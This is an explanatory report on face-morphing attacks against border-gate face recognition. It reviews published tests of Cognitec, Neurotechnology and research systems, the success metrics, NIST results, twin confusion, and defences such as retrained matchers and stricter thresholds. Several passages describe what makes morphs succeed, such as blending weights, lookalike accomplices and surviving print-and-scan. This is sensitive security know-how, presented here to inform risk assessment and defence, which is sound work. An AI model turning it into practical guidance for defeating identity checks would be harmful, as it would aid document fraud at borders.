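A later diffusion method also matched or beat landmark morphs at fooling commercial software. *Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three commercial products at the vendors' recommended thresholds for an FMR of 0.1%. On photos of real people, 98.7% of the diffusion morphs matched both subjects in all three products, compared with 70.2% to 95.9% for seven landmark methods. The result was less clear on computer-generated faces, where the diffusion morphs reached 63.6%, within the landmark methods' range of 55.8% to 74.0%.

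Another of their tests gave success rates near 100%, but it is weak evidence because the same generative model had produced both the morphs and the supposed live pictures. A comparison using pictures from working gates, including some at Lisbon and Athens airports, is more relevant to borders. In that comparison, the diffusion morphs again outperformed the landmark morphs, this time against the three commercial products and three research systems together.

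In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reported that NIST had added two kinds of diffusion morph to its evaluation of morph detectors. Di Domenico and colleagues do not name the three commercial products they tested, so their figures cannot be attributed to Cognitec or Neurotechnology.

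## What have tests of Cognitec and Neurotechnology software found?

Researchers have run thousands of morphs through version 9.4.2 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-SDK and version 10 of Neurotechnology's software, and have published results that name both products. In the test with the widest range of morphs, those made with the older landmark method matched both people almost every time on both products. Across all the tests, morphs' success rates against these two versions range from 0% to 100%. Differences in the morphing methods, the photos, the blending weights and the choice of people to pair probably explain much of that range, but teams also count successes differently.

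### How testers count a successful morph

The usual measure is the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR). In its simplest form, it uses one probe image of each person. When there are several, testers usually take each person's best score, so a morph succeeds if both people get through at least once. In *On the Influence of Ageing on Face Morph Attacks*, Venkatesh, Raja and colleagues (2020) objected that this ignores how many attempts fail. They proposed the fully mated morph presentation match rate (FMMPMR), which counts paired attempts, each comparing the morph with one picture of the first person and one of the second.

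- MMPMR = morphs that match every contributing subject ÷ all morphs tested.
- FMMPMR = paired attempts in which every contributing subject matches ÷ all paired attempts.

Suppose A and B contribute to a morph, each makes two attempts, and the threshold is 0.60:

| Paired attempt | A's score | B's score | Do both match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.72 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Second | 0.66 | 0.55 | No |

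The best scores are 0.72 and 0.64, so the morph counts as a full success towards the MMPMR. Only one of the two paired attempts succeeded, so this morph's FMMPMR is 50%. *Morphing Attack Potential* (Ferrara, Maltoni and colleagues, 2022) defines FMMPMR more strictly and requires every attempt by both people to match. Under that definition the morph fails, because one of B's attempts did not match. The studies of Cognitec and Neurotechnology use the paired count.

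The best-score version is closer to how a gate works, because a gate keeps taking pictures until one matches or time runs out. But it can overstate the attacker's chances if the test pictures vary more than a gate's would, since varied pictures give more chances of a lucky match. Kessler, Raja and colleagues (2023), in *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks*, treat MMPMR as roughly an upper bound and FMMPMR as a lower one. Their own probe photos were taken at long intervals, whereas a gate's frames are taken moments apart and look much alike.

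Both rates count a morph as successful only if it matches both the accomplice and the wanted person, although only the wanted person has to get through the gate with it. A careful attacker would probably make the morph look more like the accomplice. The accomplice would then nearly always match, so the joint rate would be close to the wanted person's own match rate.

A useless product can do well on both measures, since software that rejects nearly everyone rejects morphs too. Testers therefore sometimes report a relative rate, which adds the share of honest users the system turns away:

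Relative rate = MMPMR + FNMR

A relative rate near 0 is good, because the system rejects morphs and recognises its users. A rate near 1 is ambiguous, because it could describe an accurate system that accepts every morph or a poor one that accepts almost nobody. Kessler and colleagues tested one of the poor kind, a research model called DeepFace, which accepted very few morphs but also rejected 78% of genuine pairs at an FMR of 0.1%. A high relative rate shows that something is wrong, but a reader needs the separate rates for accepted morphs and rejected genuine pairs to know what it is.

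### A newer measure, and why it cannot rank products

An attacker may not know which software a gate runs, so a morph that fools several systems is more dangerous than one tuned to a single system. Ferrara and colleagues designed Morphing Attack Potential (MAP) to account for this. MAP is a grid whose rows are numbers of attempts and whose columns are numbers of systems. The cell in row three, column two gives the share of morphs for which each contributing subject matched in at least three attempts on at least two systems. The cell in the last row and column gives the share that worked repeatedly on every system tested.

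The test used 5,748 morphs, ten pictures of each person from a simulated gate, and four research systems. When one successful attempt per person was enough, 39.6% of the morphs fooled at least one system and 1.3% fooled all four. When all ten attempts had to succeed, 7.6% fooled at least one system. These figures are low partly because three of the four systems rejected more than a quarter of genuine pairs (two pictures of the same person), which would make those systems unusable at a border.

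MAP has since become part of an international standard, ISO/IEC 20059, which the International Organization for Standardization published in August 2025 (ISO, 2025). The standard explains how to measure the attack potential of a morphing method and how to evaluate a biometric system's resistance to morphs. It covers iris and finger images as well as faces. According to Di Domenico and colleagues, the standard recommends MAP.

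However, a MAP grid does not show which system failed. Its second column counts morphs that fooled any two systems, and the two may differ from one morph to the next. An agency choosing between Cognitec and Neurotechnology still needs the older rates, which give separate results for each product.

### The first demonstration

Specialists discussed morphs well before anyone demonstrated the attack. According to *Face Morphing Attacks*, Matthew Lewis and Philip Statham raised the problem at a conference in 2004, and a draft international standard listed morphed facial images as a vulnerability of biometric systems in 2009. *The Magic Passport*, published by Ferrara and colleagues in 2014 as part of the FIDELITY research project, showed that the attack was feasible. Scherhag and colleagues describe it as the first thorough investigation of commercial systems.

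According to a survey by Venkatesh and colleagues, the test used only 14 digital morphs of eight men and women, made with a plug-in for GIMP, a free image editor. The Bologna group later extended the set to about 80 morphs of ten men and nine women.

Fourteen morphs can show that the attack works, but they are too few to measure how often it succeeds. Even a perfect result would leave a wide margin of error. If the true success rate were 81%, all 14 would still succeed about one time in 20 (0.81^14 ≈ 0.05). This calculation assumes that the morphs are independent, which they are not, because they share eight faces.

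### Five kinds of morph against both products

Zhang, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger study in *MIPGAN*. They took 1,270 good-quality photos of 93 men and 47 women from a public research collection, paired people of the same sex whose faces a recognition system scored as similar, and made 2,500 morphs by each of five methods. Landmark-I blends two aligned photos and smooths the result, while Landmark-II adds automatic retouching and evens out the colours. The other three methods, StyleGAN and two versions of MIPGAN, use GANs.

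The team compared each morph with other photos of its two contributors, with every system's threshold set for an FMR of 0.1%, the maximum Frontex recommends. These are the results for the original digital files, with men and women combined:

| Morphing method | Cognitec 9.4.2 MMPMR | Cognitec 9.4.2 FMMPMR | Neurotechnology 10 MMPMR | Neurotechnology 10 FMMPMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark-I | 100% | 98.84% | 99.51% | 95.37% |
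| Landmark-II | 88.65% | 78.72% | 90.16% | 71.17% |
| StyleGAN | 64.68% | 41.49% | 55.06% | 29.39% |
| MIPGAN-I | 94.36% | 84.65% | 63.22% | 35.73% |
| MIPGAN-II | 92.93% | 81.59% | 57.47% | 31.45% |

Both products were highly vulnerable to Landmark-I. All 2,500 morphs matched both people at least once on Cognitec, and all but about a dozen did on Neurotechnology. The FMMPMR is nearly as high, so this success does not depend on a few favorable pictures. The choice between the two products would have made little difference to an attacker who used this method on a suitable pair.

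The products differ much more on the MIPGAN morphs. On Neurotechnology, 63% of MIPGAN-I morphs matched both people at least once, but only 36% of paired attempts succeeded. Many of those morphs worked with some pictures of a person and failed with others, so an attacker could not rely on them at a gate.

Part of the gap may arise because MIPGAN adjusts each morph repeatedly, using ArcFace to measure its likeness to both people, which tunes the picture to that system. Pictures tuned to one system often do worse on another, as Kelly and colleagues found with their approximated midpoints. This seems to have helped Neurotechnology but did not help Cognitec, whose MMPMR of 94.36% for MIPGAN-I almost equals ArcFace's 94.45%. Perhaps Cognitec 9.4.2 arranged faces much as ArcFace does, but its internal workings are not public and the scores alone can't confirm this.

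Zhang and colleagues conclude that Cognitec is more vulnerable than Neurotechnology to all five methods. Their FMMPMR figures support this, but their MMPMR figures show one exception. Landmark-II's success rate was 88.65% against Cognitec and 90.16% against Neurotechnology, a difference of about 38 morphs. Neurotechnology accepted slightly more of these morphs at least once, but Cognitec accepted them more consistently.

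Small differences like this one deserve little weight because the 2,500 morphs came from only 140 people. Each face appears in about 36 morphs on average, so a few faces that a product easily confuses with others can change the total by a point or two.

Morphs of women's faces succeeded more often than those of men's on both products. For MIPGAN-I, the success rates were 98.57% for women and 93.35% for men on Cognitec, and 80.98% and 58.18% on Neurotechnology. A single threshold that is looser in practice for women could explain the difference, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the separate false match rates needed to check this.

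Both products recognised every genuine pair in this collection, so their FNMR was zero and the relative rate equals the MMPMR. Poor software therefore doesn't explain the high morph match rates. The zero FNMR also suggests that the photos were easy to match, whereas the Frankfurt gates rejected about 5% of honest travellers. Poorer live pictures would lower the scores of morphs as well as those of genuine photos.

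### Printing, scanning and compression

Zhang and colleagues imitated a paper application by printing each morph on a dye-sublimation photo printer, which leaves no dot pattern, and scanning the print at 300 dots per inch. They also made a version of each scan compressed to 15 kilobytes to fit on a passport chip. The table shows the MMPMR at each stage.

| Morphing method | Cognitec: digital | Cognitec: scanned | Cognitec: scanned and compressed | Neurotechnology: digital | Neurotechnology: scanned | Neurotechnology: scanned and compressed |
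|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark-I | 100% | 97.64% | 97.84% | 99.51% | 96.32% | 94.30% |
| Landmark-II | 88.65% | 91.85% | 90.61% | 90.16% | 90.59% | 83.50% |
| StyleGAN | 64.68% | 61.72% | 58.92% | 55.06% | 36.36% | 35.62% |
| MIPGAN-I | 94.36% | 92.97% | 92.29% | 63.22% | 40.46% | 61.66% |
| MIPGAN-II | 92.93% | 80.56% | 90.24% | 57.47% | 51.72% | 54.94% |

Landmark morphs survived the process well. Even after compression, 94% or more of the Landmark-I morphs still matched both people at least once on either product. On the stricter measure, FMMPMR, Landmark-I fell from 95.37% to 79.25% on Neurotechnology, but only from 98.84% to 97.30% on Cognitec. A paper application is therefore weak protection against a morph matching both people.

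Some entries look wrong. For example, Cognitec's combined rate for scanned MIPGAN-II morphs is listed as 80.56%, but its rates are 90.74% for men and 95.30% for women, and a combined rate cannot be lower than both. Judging by the mix of men and women in the other rows, it should be about 91.6%, which would also remove the odd dip in that row.

Neurotechnology's figures for MIPGAN-I are harder to correct. The MMPMR drops by 23 percentage points when the morphs are scanned and returns almost to its original level when the scans are compressed, although compression only discards detail. For the compressed scans, the FMMPMR is 53.52% for men and 30.50% for women. This is the reverse of the usual order, so someone may have swapped the two entries. For scanned Landmark-I morphs of men, Cognitec's FMMPMR is slightly higher than its MMPMR. That should be impossible if every morph counts equally,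 but it could happen if the team pooled all the attempts and some people had more photos than others.

This doesn't affect the main result for landmark morphs, which holds at every stage. But the figures for scanned GAN morphs are too unreliable to show how much a paper application protects Neurotechnology's software.

### Does a GAN morph threaten a gate as much as a landmark morph?

Earlier in 2020, much the same team had tested Cognitec 9.4.2 and ArcFace. *Can GAN Generated Morphs Threaten Face Recognition Systems Equally as Landmark Based* (Venkatesh, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that morphs made by the GANs of the time were less of a threat than landmark morphs. On Cognitec, landmark morphs had an MMPMR of 100% and an FMMPMR of 98.91%, compared with 64.68% and 41.49% for StyleGAN morphs. MorGAN morphs, which were much smaller images, never matched both people.

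Two reasons have been suggested for StyleGAN's weaker results. Its faces look clean, but they match the shape of the two contributors' features less closely than landmark morphs do. The network was also trained on a different set of photos and tended to reproduce their characteristics. MIPGAN later closed most of the gap on Cognitec.

Both papers give the same StyleGAN results for Cognitec to two decimal places. They also both describe 2,500 morphs and 140 people, with the same split between men and women. The papers almost certainly report the same experiment, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

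ArcFace's MMPMR for StyleGAN morphs, on the other hand, rose from 39% in the earlier paper to 72.80% in the later one, with the threshold set for an FMR of 0.1% both times. Neither paper explains the change. A different copy of ArcFace or a threshold derived from different photos could have caused it. Venkatesh and colleagues called Cognitec more vulnerable than ArcFace and attributed this to Cognitec's greater tolerance of varied photos, but Zhang and colleagues then ranked ArcFace as the most vulnerable of their five systems. Since a system's rate can nearly double between two papers from the same group, a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one product is more vulnerable than another.

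### Do morphs still work as faces age?

Most morph tests use photos taken fairly close together in time. In the ageing study, Venkatesh and colleagues made landmark morphs from an older public collection, using blending weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and compared them with later photos of the contributors. The gap between photos was one to two years for one group of 1,002 people and two to five years for the other group of 516. The table gives the FMMPMR, which here should equal the MMPMR because each person had one later photo.

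| Second person's share of the morph | Cognitec, 1–2 years | Cognitec, 2–5 years | Neurotechnology, 1–2 years | Neurotechnology, 2–5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 66.24% | 58.47% | 18.42% | 17.29% |
| 0.5 | 95.07% | 93.81% | 56.96% | 51.27% |
| 0.7 | 67.32% | 58.18% | 18.21% | 15.61% |

The longer gap made little difference to equal blends. Cognitec's rate fell by about one point and Neurotechnology's by about six. For uneven blends, Cognitec's rate fell by eight or nine points, probably because the less represented person had a smaller margin over the threshold to begin with. These figures give little evidence that morphed passports will stop working after a few years, though the study covers only the first half of a ten-year passport's life. The two groups also contain different numbers of people, so some of the change may come from who was in them. It is also unclear which photos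 were used for the attack. According to the paper's text, they were the latest ones, but according to a label in its data summary, they were taken only one to eight months after the first.

The blending weight mattered far more than age. Reducing the wanted person's share of the blend from 50% to 30% cut Neurotechnology's rate by about two-thirds and Cognitec's by about a third. Ferrara and colleagues found a similar drop with their four research systems, where the proportion of morphs that fooled at least one system fell from 53.5% to 25.8%. Making a morph more likely to satisfy the passport office therefore makes it much less likely to match the wanted person at the gate.

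The large gap between the products is less trustworthy, because the team used Cognitec to choose the pairs. They kept pairs of different people whom Cognitec already matched, with high scores, at the threshold for an FMR of 0.1%. Cognitec was therefore likely to accept more of the blends than Neurotechnology, which may have told many of the pairs apart. In principle, the wanted person in such a pair could have used the accomplice's ordinary passport instead of a morph.

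The number of pairs is also hard to explain. The 1,002 people were split into separate groups of 251, 500 and 251, which allows 187,500 pairs within the groups. An FMR of 0.1% would produce about 190 false matches among them. Yet the 10,538 morphs, at three per pair, imply about 3,500 pairs. Either the description of the selection is imprecise, or Cognitec's threshold falsely matched about 2% of pairs on these photos instead of 0.1%. If the threshold was that loose, the Cognitec figures describe a more permissive setting than Frontex allows. Thresholds often give different error rates on new photos, as the Frankfurt project found with vendors' recommended settings.

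Neurotechnology 10 is the clearest example of why quoting one number per product can mislead. Its FMMPMR for equal landmark blends was 95.37% in the MIPGAN study and 56.96% here, with the same version and nominal FMR. The photos, morphing tool, choice of pairs and time between pictures all differed, and nobody has separated their effects.

### Twins and lookalikes

In *Vulnerability of Face Morphing Attacks*, Ramachandra, Venkatesh and colleagues (2023) studied how much a lookalike accomplice helps an attacker. They made landmark morphs of 16 pairs of lookalikes and 16 pairs of identical twins. For comparison, they also morphed pairs of people from the same two photo collections who were neither twins nor lookalikes. They tested Cognitec 9.4.2 and ArcFace but not Neurotechnology.

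They report a generalised form of MAP that can allow for several attempts, several systems and pictures the software fails to process. For a single system that processes every picture, it comes to the same thing as the paired FMMPMR. These are the results for Cognitec:

| Pairs morphed | 0.3 share | 0.5 share | 0.7 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalikes | 93.1% | 100% | 93.75% |
| Ordinary pairs from the lookalike collection | 2.31% | 60.47% | 6.32% |
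| Identical twins | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary pairs from the twin collection | 21.96% | 91.8% | 28.91% |

A lookalike accomplice largely removes the trade-off over blending weights. Morphs with a 30% share of one face almost never worked for both people in ordinary pairs from the same collection, but worked more than nine times in ten with lookalikes. A wanted person with a good lookalike could therefore submit a photo that is mostly the accomplice's face and still expect to match it. Separate weights for shape and colour may help the attacker further. Ferrara and Franco (2022) note in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing* that recognition software, like people, is more sensitive to a face's texture than to its geometry, and that using two weights significantly improves an attacker's chances, especially with lookalikes.

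The 100% result for twins shows little about the effect of morphing, because one twin might well have passed with the other's ordinary passport. Ramachandra and colleagues report that Cognitec's scores for comparing one twin with the other overlapped heavily with its scores for comparing two photos of the same person. Software that struggles to tell twins apart will accept a blend of them, whatever weight each face is given. The same objection applies to some of the lookalikes, because earlier researchers had found them with the help of face recognition software.

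Ramachandra and colleagues conclude that lookalikes are a greater threat than twins. Their score across both systems supports this, as do the results for ArcFace, which accepted 96.88% of equal blends of lookalikes and 70.62% of equal blends of twins. Cognitec's results do not, because it accepted every twin morph. ArcFace, however, was more vulnerable than Cognitec to equal blends of ordinary pairs from the lookalike collection. It accepted 80.23% of them, 20 percentage points more than Cognitec did.

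The sample is too small for fine comparisons. There were 96 morphs of each kind, spread over three weights, so a single morph changes a result by about three percentage points. But the difference between 2% and 93% is far too large for the small sample to explain.

### Chosen pairs and old versions

An attacker who can search for an accomplice would choose someone with a similar face, so a test on random pairs would understate the danger. Kessler and colleagues measured the effect by pairing people according to how close their faces were in a recognition system and comparing their morphs with those of random pairs. The random pairs still shared a sex and an ethnic group and were within five years of each other in age. With landmark morphs made by the Bologna group's software, about 70% to 90% of the morphs of chosen pairs fooled at least four of six systems with at least one attempt, compared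 with 47% for random pairs.

They also found that a system accepts more morphs when it was used to choose the face pairs. This supports the suspicion about Cognitec's results in the ageing study. *MorCode* (Reddy PN, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2024) avoided this bias by using Neurotechnology's software to pair faces and then leaving it out of the attack test.

Kessler and colleagues tested six systems, two of them commercial products. Both products ran at the threshold their vendors recommended for an FMR of 0.1%, and both accepted most morphs, even of random pairs. The paper doesn't name the products, so the result can't be attributed to Cognitec or Neurotechnology. It suggests that careful pairing is not always necessary against commercial software, although the 60% for ordinary pairs on Cognitec in the twin study shows that pairing sometimes matters a good deal.

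The age of the software is a more serious limit on what these tests can show about gates in 2026. The 2020 studies used Cognitec 9.4.2, as did the twin study in 2023. Both companies have since sent newer algorithms to NIST, and Neurotechnology's error rates on ordinary photos have kept falling. But greater accuracy doesn't necessarily make software more resistant to attack. Reddy PN and colleagues take NIST's results across vendors to mean that more accurate systems are more vulnerable to morphs. The old figures therefore don't necessarily overstate the present danger, and they may understate it.

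Later studies have mostly avoided testing named products. Reddy PN and colleagues say that licence costs kept them from using other commercial software. Ferrara and colleagues left commercial systems out of their MAP test to avoid revealing weaknesses in working gates. Di Domenico and colleagues tested three commercial products in 2026 but didn't name them. This caution is understandable, but it means a border agency can't tell whether the recent figures apply to its own software, and the public figures for named products may be for versions it no longer runs.

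All four studies that name Cognitec include a note that their results do not necessarily show the best the algorithm can do. Different settings might have produced better results, and an agency that calibrates its own threshold could well get them. Neurotechnology has developed a separate morph detector, which could stop a morph that the matcher would have accepted. The detector's performance does not show how the company's current matcher scores morphs. Measuring that would require running the current SDK on pairs the company did not choose and reporting how often each pair matches with and without the morph.

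## Do more accurate face recognition systems resist morphs better?

More accurate systems generally don't resist morphs better. In May 2026 Mei Ngan of NIST presented results for systems from five leading developers, Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC. Biometric Update reported that the systems' miss rates on ordinary photos had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little if at all.

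Ngan's graphs cover much newer versions of Cognitec's and Neurotechnology's algorithms than the ones academic studies tested. Biometric Update's account gives the direction of the trend but no percentages, so it provides no new figures to replace the old ones. It suggests that an agency upgrading to a vendor's latest matcher will turn away fewer honest travellers but gain little protection against morphs.

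### What NIST measures

For each algorithm, NIST measures the MMPMR, which is the share of morphs that match both contributors, and the FNMR, which is the share of genuine pairs of ordinary photos that the algorithm rejects. NIST plots one against the other, so a good algorithm appears in the bottom left corner, where both rates are low. Most of the points come from NIST's general test of one-to-one comparison, where the software was not necessarily designed to resist morphs. The rest come from a separate track for software built to resist them. A table alongside the graph lists both rates for each recent algorithm, so an agency that knows which algorithm its gates use can look up its rates.

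Both rates use a threshold set for an FMR of 0.01%, which is ten times stricter than the Frontex limit of 0.1% that most academic studies use. In an experiment described below, the research system ArcFace accepted about 76% of morphs at an FMR of 0.1% and about 58% at 0.01%. NIST's percentages therefore cannot be compared directly with the earlier results for Cognitec 9.4.2 and Neurotechnology 10, and a gate running at the Frontex limit would probably accept more morphs than NIST's graph shows.

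Ngan and Grother note that a system's sensitivity also depends on how the morph was made. NIST's collection ranges from crude blends with visible flaws to pictures with almost no trace of editing.

### How tolerance helps a morph

Ordinary face recognition has become much more accurate. Grother, Ngan and Watson report in *NIST Symposium* that algorithms from ROC, formerly Rank One Computing, rejected 28% of genuine pairs in 2017 and less than 0.2% in 2023, both at an FMR of one in a million. Most of that gain comes from better tolerance of changes in a person's appearance. Grother (2026) illustrates this in *Face Recognition* with two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2014 algorithm from Cogent gave the pair a score that nearly half of all pairs of strangers would reach. Recent algorithms from Idemia and Paravision gave it a score that fewer than one in two million would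 reach.

Software that tolerates more differences between two pictures of one person also tends to tolerate the differences between a morph and each contributor's real face. Busch (2025) calls this side effect the morphing attack paradox in *Challenges for Automated Face Recognition Systems*.

Testers measure the false match rate without morphs, so it does not limit this tendency. A developer can lower the similarity scores for pairs of different people without changing how the software scores a morph. An algorithm can therefore improve on both of the usual error rates and still accept as many morphs as before.

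Grother and colleagues state that every modern algorithm NIST has tested is vulnerable to morphs, and so are the operational matchers that parts of the US government have tested. The results for operational matchers are more informative for border agencies because most of the algorithms submitted to NIST are prototypes.

### Some accurate algorithms accept fewer morphs

Tolerance doesn't explain everything, because algorithms with similar FNMRs accept different shares of morphs. In *FRVT MORPH*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022) picked out four algorithms that show how much those shares can differ. The last column adds the two rates, as the relative rate does.

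| Algorithm | MMPMR | FNMR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| visteam-001, designed to resist morphs | 4.8% | 11.2% | 16.0% |
| visteam-003, general purpose | 39% | 1.2% | 40.2% |
| cybercore-002, general purpose | 24% | under 1% | under 25% |
| tinkoff-001, general purpose | 11% | 2.4% | 13.4% |

The two visteam algorithms, both from the University of Coimbra, fit the paradox well. The resistant one accepted about an eighth as many morphs as the general one, but it rejected nine times as many genuine pairs. At a gate used by a million honest travellers, the resistant one would send about 112,000 to an officer, compared with 12,000 for the general one. The resistant algorithm's FNMR is more than twice the 5% maximum that Frontex recommends.

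The other two are harder to reconcile with the trade-off. Cybercore-002 did better than visteam-003 on both measures, and tinkoff-001 had a lower sum than the algorithm designed to resist morphs. The trade-off is therefore only a tendency among algorithms. Something in how developers train the software, or in how the software prepares a picture, can reduce morph acceptance without a matching loss of accuracy.

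It is unclear what that something was. An algorithm may also reject morphs for a bad reason, such as mishandling a particular file size, and NIST's work on twins contains likely examples. Even if we take its results at face value, cybercore-002 matched about one morph in four to both people. These results are also four years old, and the trend Ngan reported in 2026 suggests that the leading vendors have not found a way to combine high accuracy with strong resistance.

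### Training software to reject morphs

One approach is to train the software on morphs. *TetraLoss* (Ibsen, Gonzalez-Soler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first team to try this retrained the last layer of an existing network. The team also made "morphs" from two photos of the same person and treated them as genuine. Morphs often contain visible flaws, and without these examples the network might have learned to spot the flaws instead of judging identity.

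Ibsen and colleagues left the existing recognition system alone and put a small network on top of it. The small network takes the vector that the system computes for a face and turns it into a new vector of the same size, 512 numbers. Training uses four pictures at a time: a photo of one person (a), another photo of that person (p), a photo of a stranger (n), and a morph to which the first person contributed (b). It adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, averaged over many such sets:

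loss = max{ d(a, p) + m − min[ d(a, n), d(a, b) ], 0 }

The distance between two vectors is d, and m is a fixed margin, which the team set to 3. Suppose the two photos of one person are 0.5 apart, the stranger is 1.3 away and the morph is 0.8 away. The loss uses the smaller of the last two distances, so it is 0.5 + 3 − 0.8 = 2.7. Training can reduce it by drawing the two genuine photos together or by pushing the morph away. Once the morph is more than 1.3 away, the stranger is nearer, and training pushes the stranger away instead. A simpler version, triplet loss, uses only three pictures, so if the third is always a morph, the network has no strangers to learn from.

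The team trained the network on photos of 529 people and tested it with three research systems on a different collection. These results are for the larger version of ArcFace. The original system rejected almost no genuine pairs at any of the three settings, so its sum of errors is roughly the share of morphs it accepted.

| FMR | Original: morphs accepted | TetraLoss: morphs accepted | TetraLoss: genuine pairs rejected | Triplet loss: morphs accepted | Triplet loss: genuine pairs rejected |
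|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 76% | 27% | 1% | 8% | 17% |
| 0.01% | about 58% | 14% | 3% | 3% | 36% |
| 0.001% | about 28% | 6% | 10% | 1% | 56% |

At the Frontex limit of 0.1%, TetraLoss cut the number of accepted morphs by about two-thirds and rejected only one genuine pair in 100. Triplet loss stopped more morphs but rejected far too many honest users for a busy border. The other two systems, MagFace and AdaFace, gave similar results.

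Several things limit what a border agency can conclude from this. All the morphs came from landmark tools, so the test doesn't cover GAN or diffusion morphs. One of the two tools that made the test morphs also made the pictures the team used to check progress during training, which may have improved the results. The benefit also shrinks as the threshold rises. With the smaller version of ArcFace at an FMR of 0.001%, TetraLoss had a combined error of 32%, worse than the original's 25%.

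Adding a separate morph detector to the original system did not help in this experiment. When the team averaged the detector's score with the recognition score, the scores of morphs fell. But the threshold needed for each FMR fell too, so the system accepted as many morphs as before. The detector used the same vectors as the recognition software, so its score added little new information. Researchers have since tried altering the suspect photo before the comparison, which avoids retraining.

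### What a stricter threshold costs

The table also shows that a simpler remedy, raising the threshold, worked as well as retraining on these photos. Unmodified ArcFace at an FMR of 0.001% accepted about 28% of morphs, practically the same as TetraLoss at 0.1%, and still rejected almost no genuine pairs. Combining the two remedies helped further. TetraLoss at 0.01% accepted half as many morphs as either remedy alone, though it rejected 3% of genuine pairs.

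Ibsen and colleagues nevertheless warn that a more conservative threshold would bring an unacceptably high FNMR. A high enough threshold would do that, but how high depends on the photos. Neurotechnology reports that in NIST's tests, its current algorithm kept the FNMR far below 5% on visa and border photos at an FMR of one in a million, but had a much higher FNMR on poorly framed kiosk photos, even at a looser threshold. An agency with good cameras and lighting probably has a lot of room to raise its threshold, far more than one with poor equipment.

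NIST's graph holds the FMR fixed, so the only benefit of better software is that it rejects fewer honest people. An agency could instead hold the FNMR fixed and use the gain in accuracy to raise the threshold. It would be well worth measuring how many morphs Cognitec or Neurotechnology software would accept at an FMR of one in a million, which neither the academic tests of named products nor NIST's graph shows.

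Agencies tend to use greater accuracy to reduce false rejections rather than to resist morphs. Ngan and Grother say that operators generally configure gates to minimise false rejections where traffic is heavy and fraud is rare. They suggest that an agency adding a morph detector might make its face matching slightly less strict to keep the total number of rejections down. They acknowledge that this could let in more impostors. It would also make it easier for a morph to match, so the gate would rely more on the detector to catch morphs.

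A high threshold will not stop every morph, even with better cameras. A morph of two people who already look alike scores high against both, and some real faces are similar enough to match at almost any practical threshold. Busch gives the example of Mei Ngan and her sister, whom algorithms from Idemia and Paravision both matched as the same person, with scores that fewer than one in about two million pairs of strangers would reach.

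### Twins and the same weakness

In 2011, Paone, Pruitt and colleagues tested Cognitec 8.3.2.0 and Neurotechnology's VeriLook 4.0 on identical twins in *Facial recognition of identical twins*. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) reported a much larger test in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, running 478 algorithms on 5,938 photos of 698 pairs of twins, with no morphs. They set each algorithm's threshold for an FMR of 0.01% between people who were not twins.

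Most of the algorithms matched identical twins to each other more than 99% of the time. Most also matched same-sex fraternal twins, even though fraternal twins share only about half their genes. The table lists an earlier and a later algorithm from each of three developers in Ngan's 2026 graphs. The FNMR is for visa photos compared with border photos, and the other columns show how often the software wrongly matched twins. The last column covers same-sex twins in immigration photos, and NIST did not know which of them were identical.

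| Algorithm and date | FNMR | Identical twins | Same-sex fraternal twins | Twins in immigration photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cognitec-002, February 2021 | 1.04% | 99.3% | 72.5% | 75.8% |
| cognitec-004, February 2022 | 0.72% | 99.4% | 77.5% | 79.3% |
| idemia-005, October 2019 | 0.64% | 99.5% | 71.4% | 74.0% |
| idemia-008, July 2021 | 0.25% | 99.6% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| innovatrics-006, August 2019 | 0.40% | 99.1% | 72.1% | 74.8% |
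| innovatrics-008, December 2021 | 0.32% | 99.3% | 81.9% | 82.1% |

Hanaoka and colleagues conclude that the ability to tell same-sex twins apart did not improve as accuracy did. For these three developers it got worse, as each later algorithm rejected fewer genuine pairs but confused more twins. The samples are small. The steps between the rates for fraternal twins imply about 276 comparisons, so Cognitec's rise of five percentage points comes from about 14 of them. But the results for all three developers moved in the same direction on both sets of photos, as the tolerance explanation predicts.

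The false matches are a problem for gates even without morphing. Grother puts identical twins at 0.7% of the US population and fraternal twins at 2.4%. A person with an identical twin has a good chance of getting through a gate on the twin's ordinary passport, and many same-sex fraternal twins could too. Hanaoka and colleagues say that a threshold high enough to stop this would raise the FNMR to "operationally useless levels".

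A few algorithms seemed better at telling twins apart. Aigen-002 matched only 47.5% of identical twins in the high-quality portraits, while keeping its FNMR on ordinary photos below 2%. On the immigration photos, however, it matched 72% of twins, much like other algorithms. Glory-004 matched 49.7% of identical twins but also 35.3% of twins of different sexes, whom most algorithms almost never match, which would be odd if it could really tell similar faces apart. The portrait files were very large, and NIST found that some algorithms could not process them properly. Glory's two previous entries failed to produce a template for most or all of them. The low match rates probably reflect trouble with the files, and a low score on morphs could have a similar cause.

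Biometric Update reports that NIST hopes "the morphing problem may naturally go away" if developers concentrate on telling twins apart. This is plausible because software that can distinguish two people with nearly the same features must be using details that current systems ignore, and those details would often differ between a morph and the person holding the passport.

Hanaoka and colleagues suggest skin as a source of such details, because pores and fine texture are not fixed by genes the way face shape is. They cite an algorithm patented in the 2000s that could tell twins apart by skin texture in portraits with at least 120 pixels between the eyes. Many current networks shrink their input for speed and lose this detail. Success with twins might not carry over completely to morphs, because a blend would blur both people's skin but could keep faint traces of each person's moles and scars.

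Gates would need better pictures as well as better software. Frontex's minimum resolution for the live picture is below those 120 pixels, and chip photos are so heavily compressed that they lose much of the fine texture needed to compare skin.

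## Can masks, printed photos or disguises fool the gate?

Masks, printed photos and disguises can fool the matching software. In tests, commercial products have matched anywhere from 0% to 100% of these attacks, depending on the type of attack and the matching threshold. None of these tests took place at a working gate, and most ran the matcher with no attack detection and no officer watching. Copies of a photo fool the software most reliably, but they are also the easiest attack for an officer to notice.

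### Impersonation and concealment

Busch explains that ISO/IEC 30107, the international standard on presentation attacks, distinguishes between impostors, who try to match another person's reference image, and concealers, who try not to match their own.

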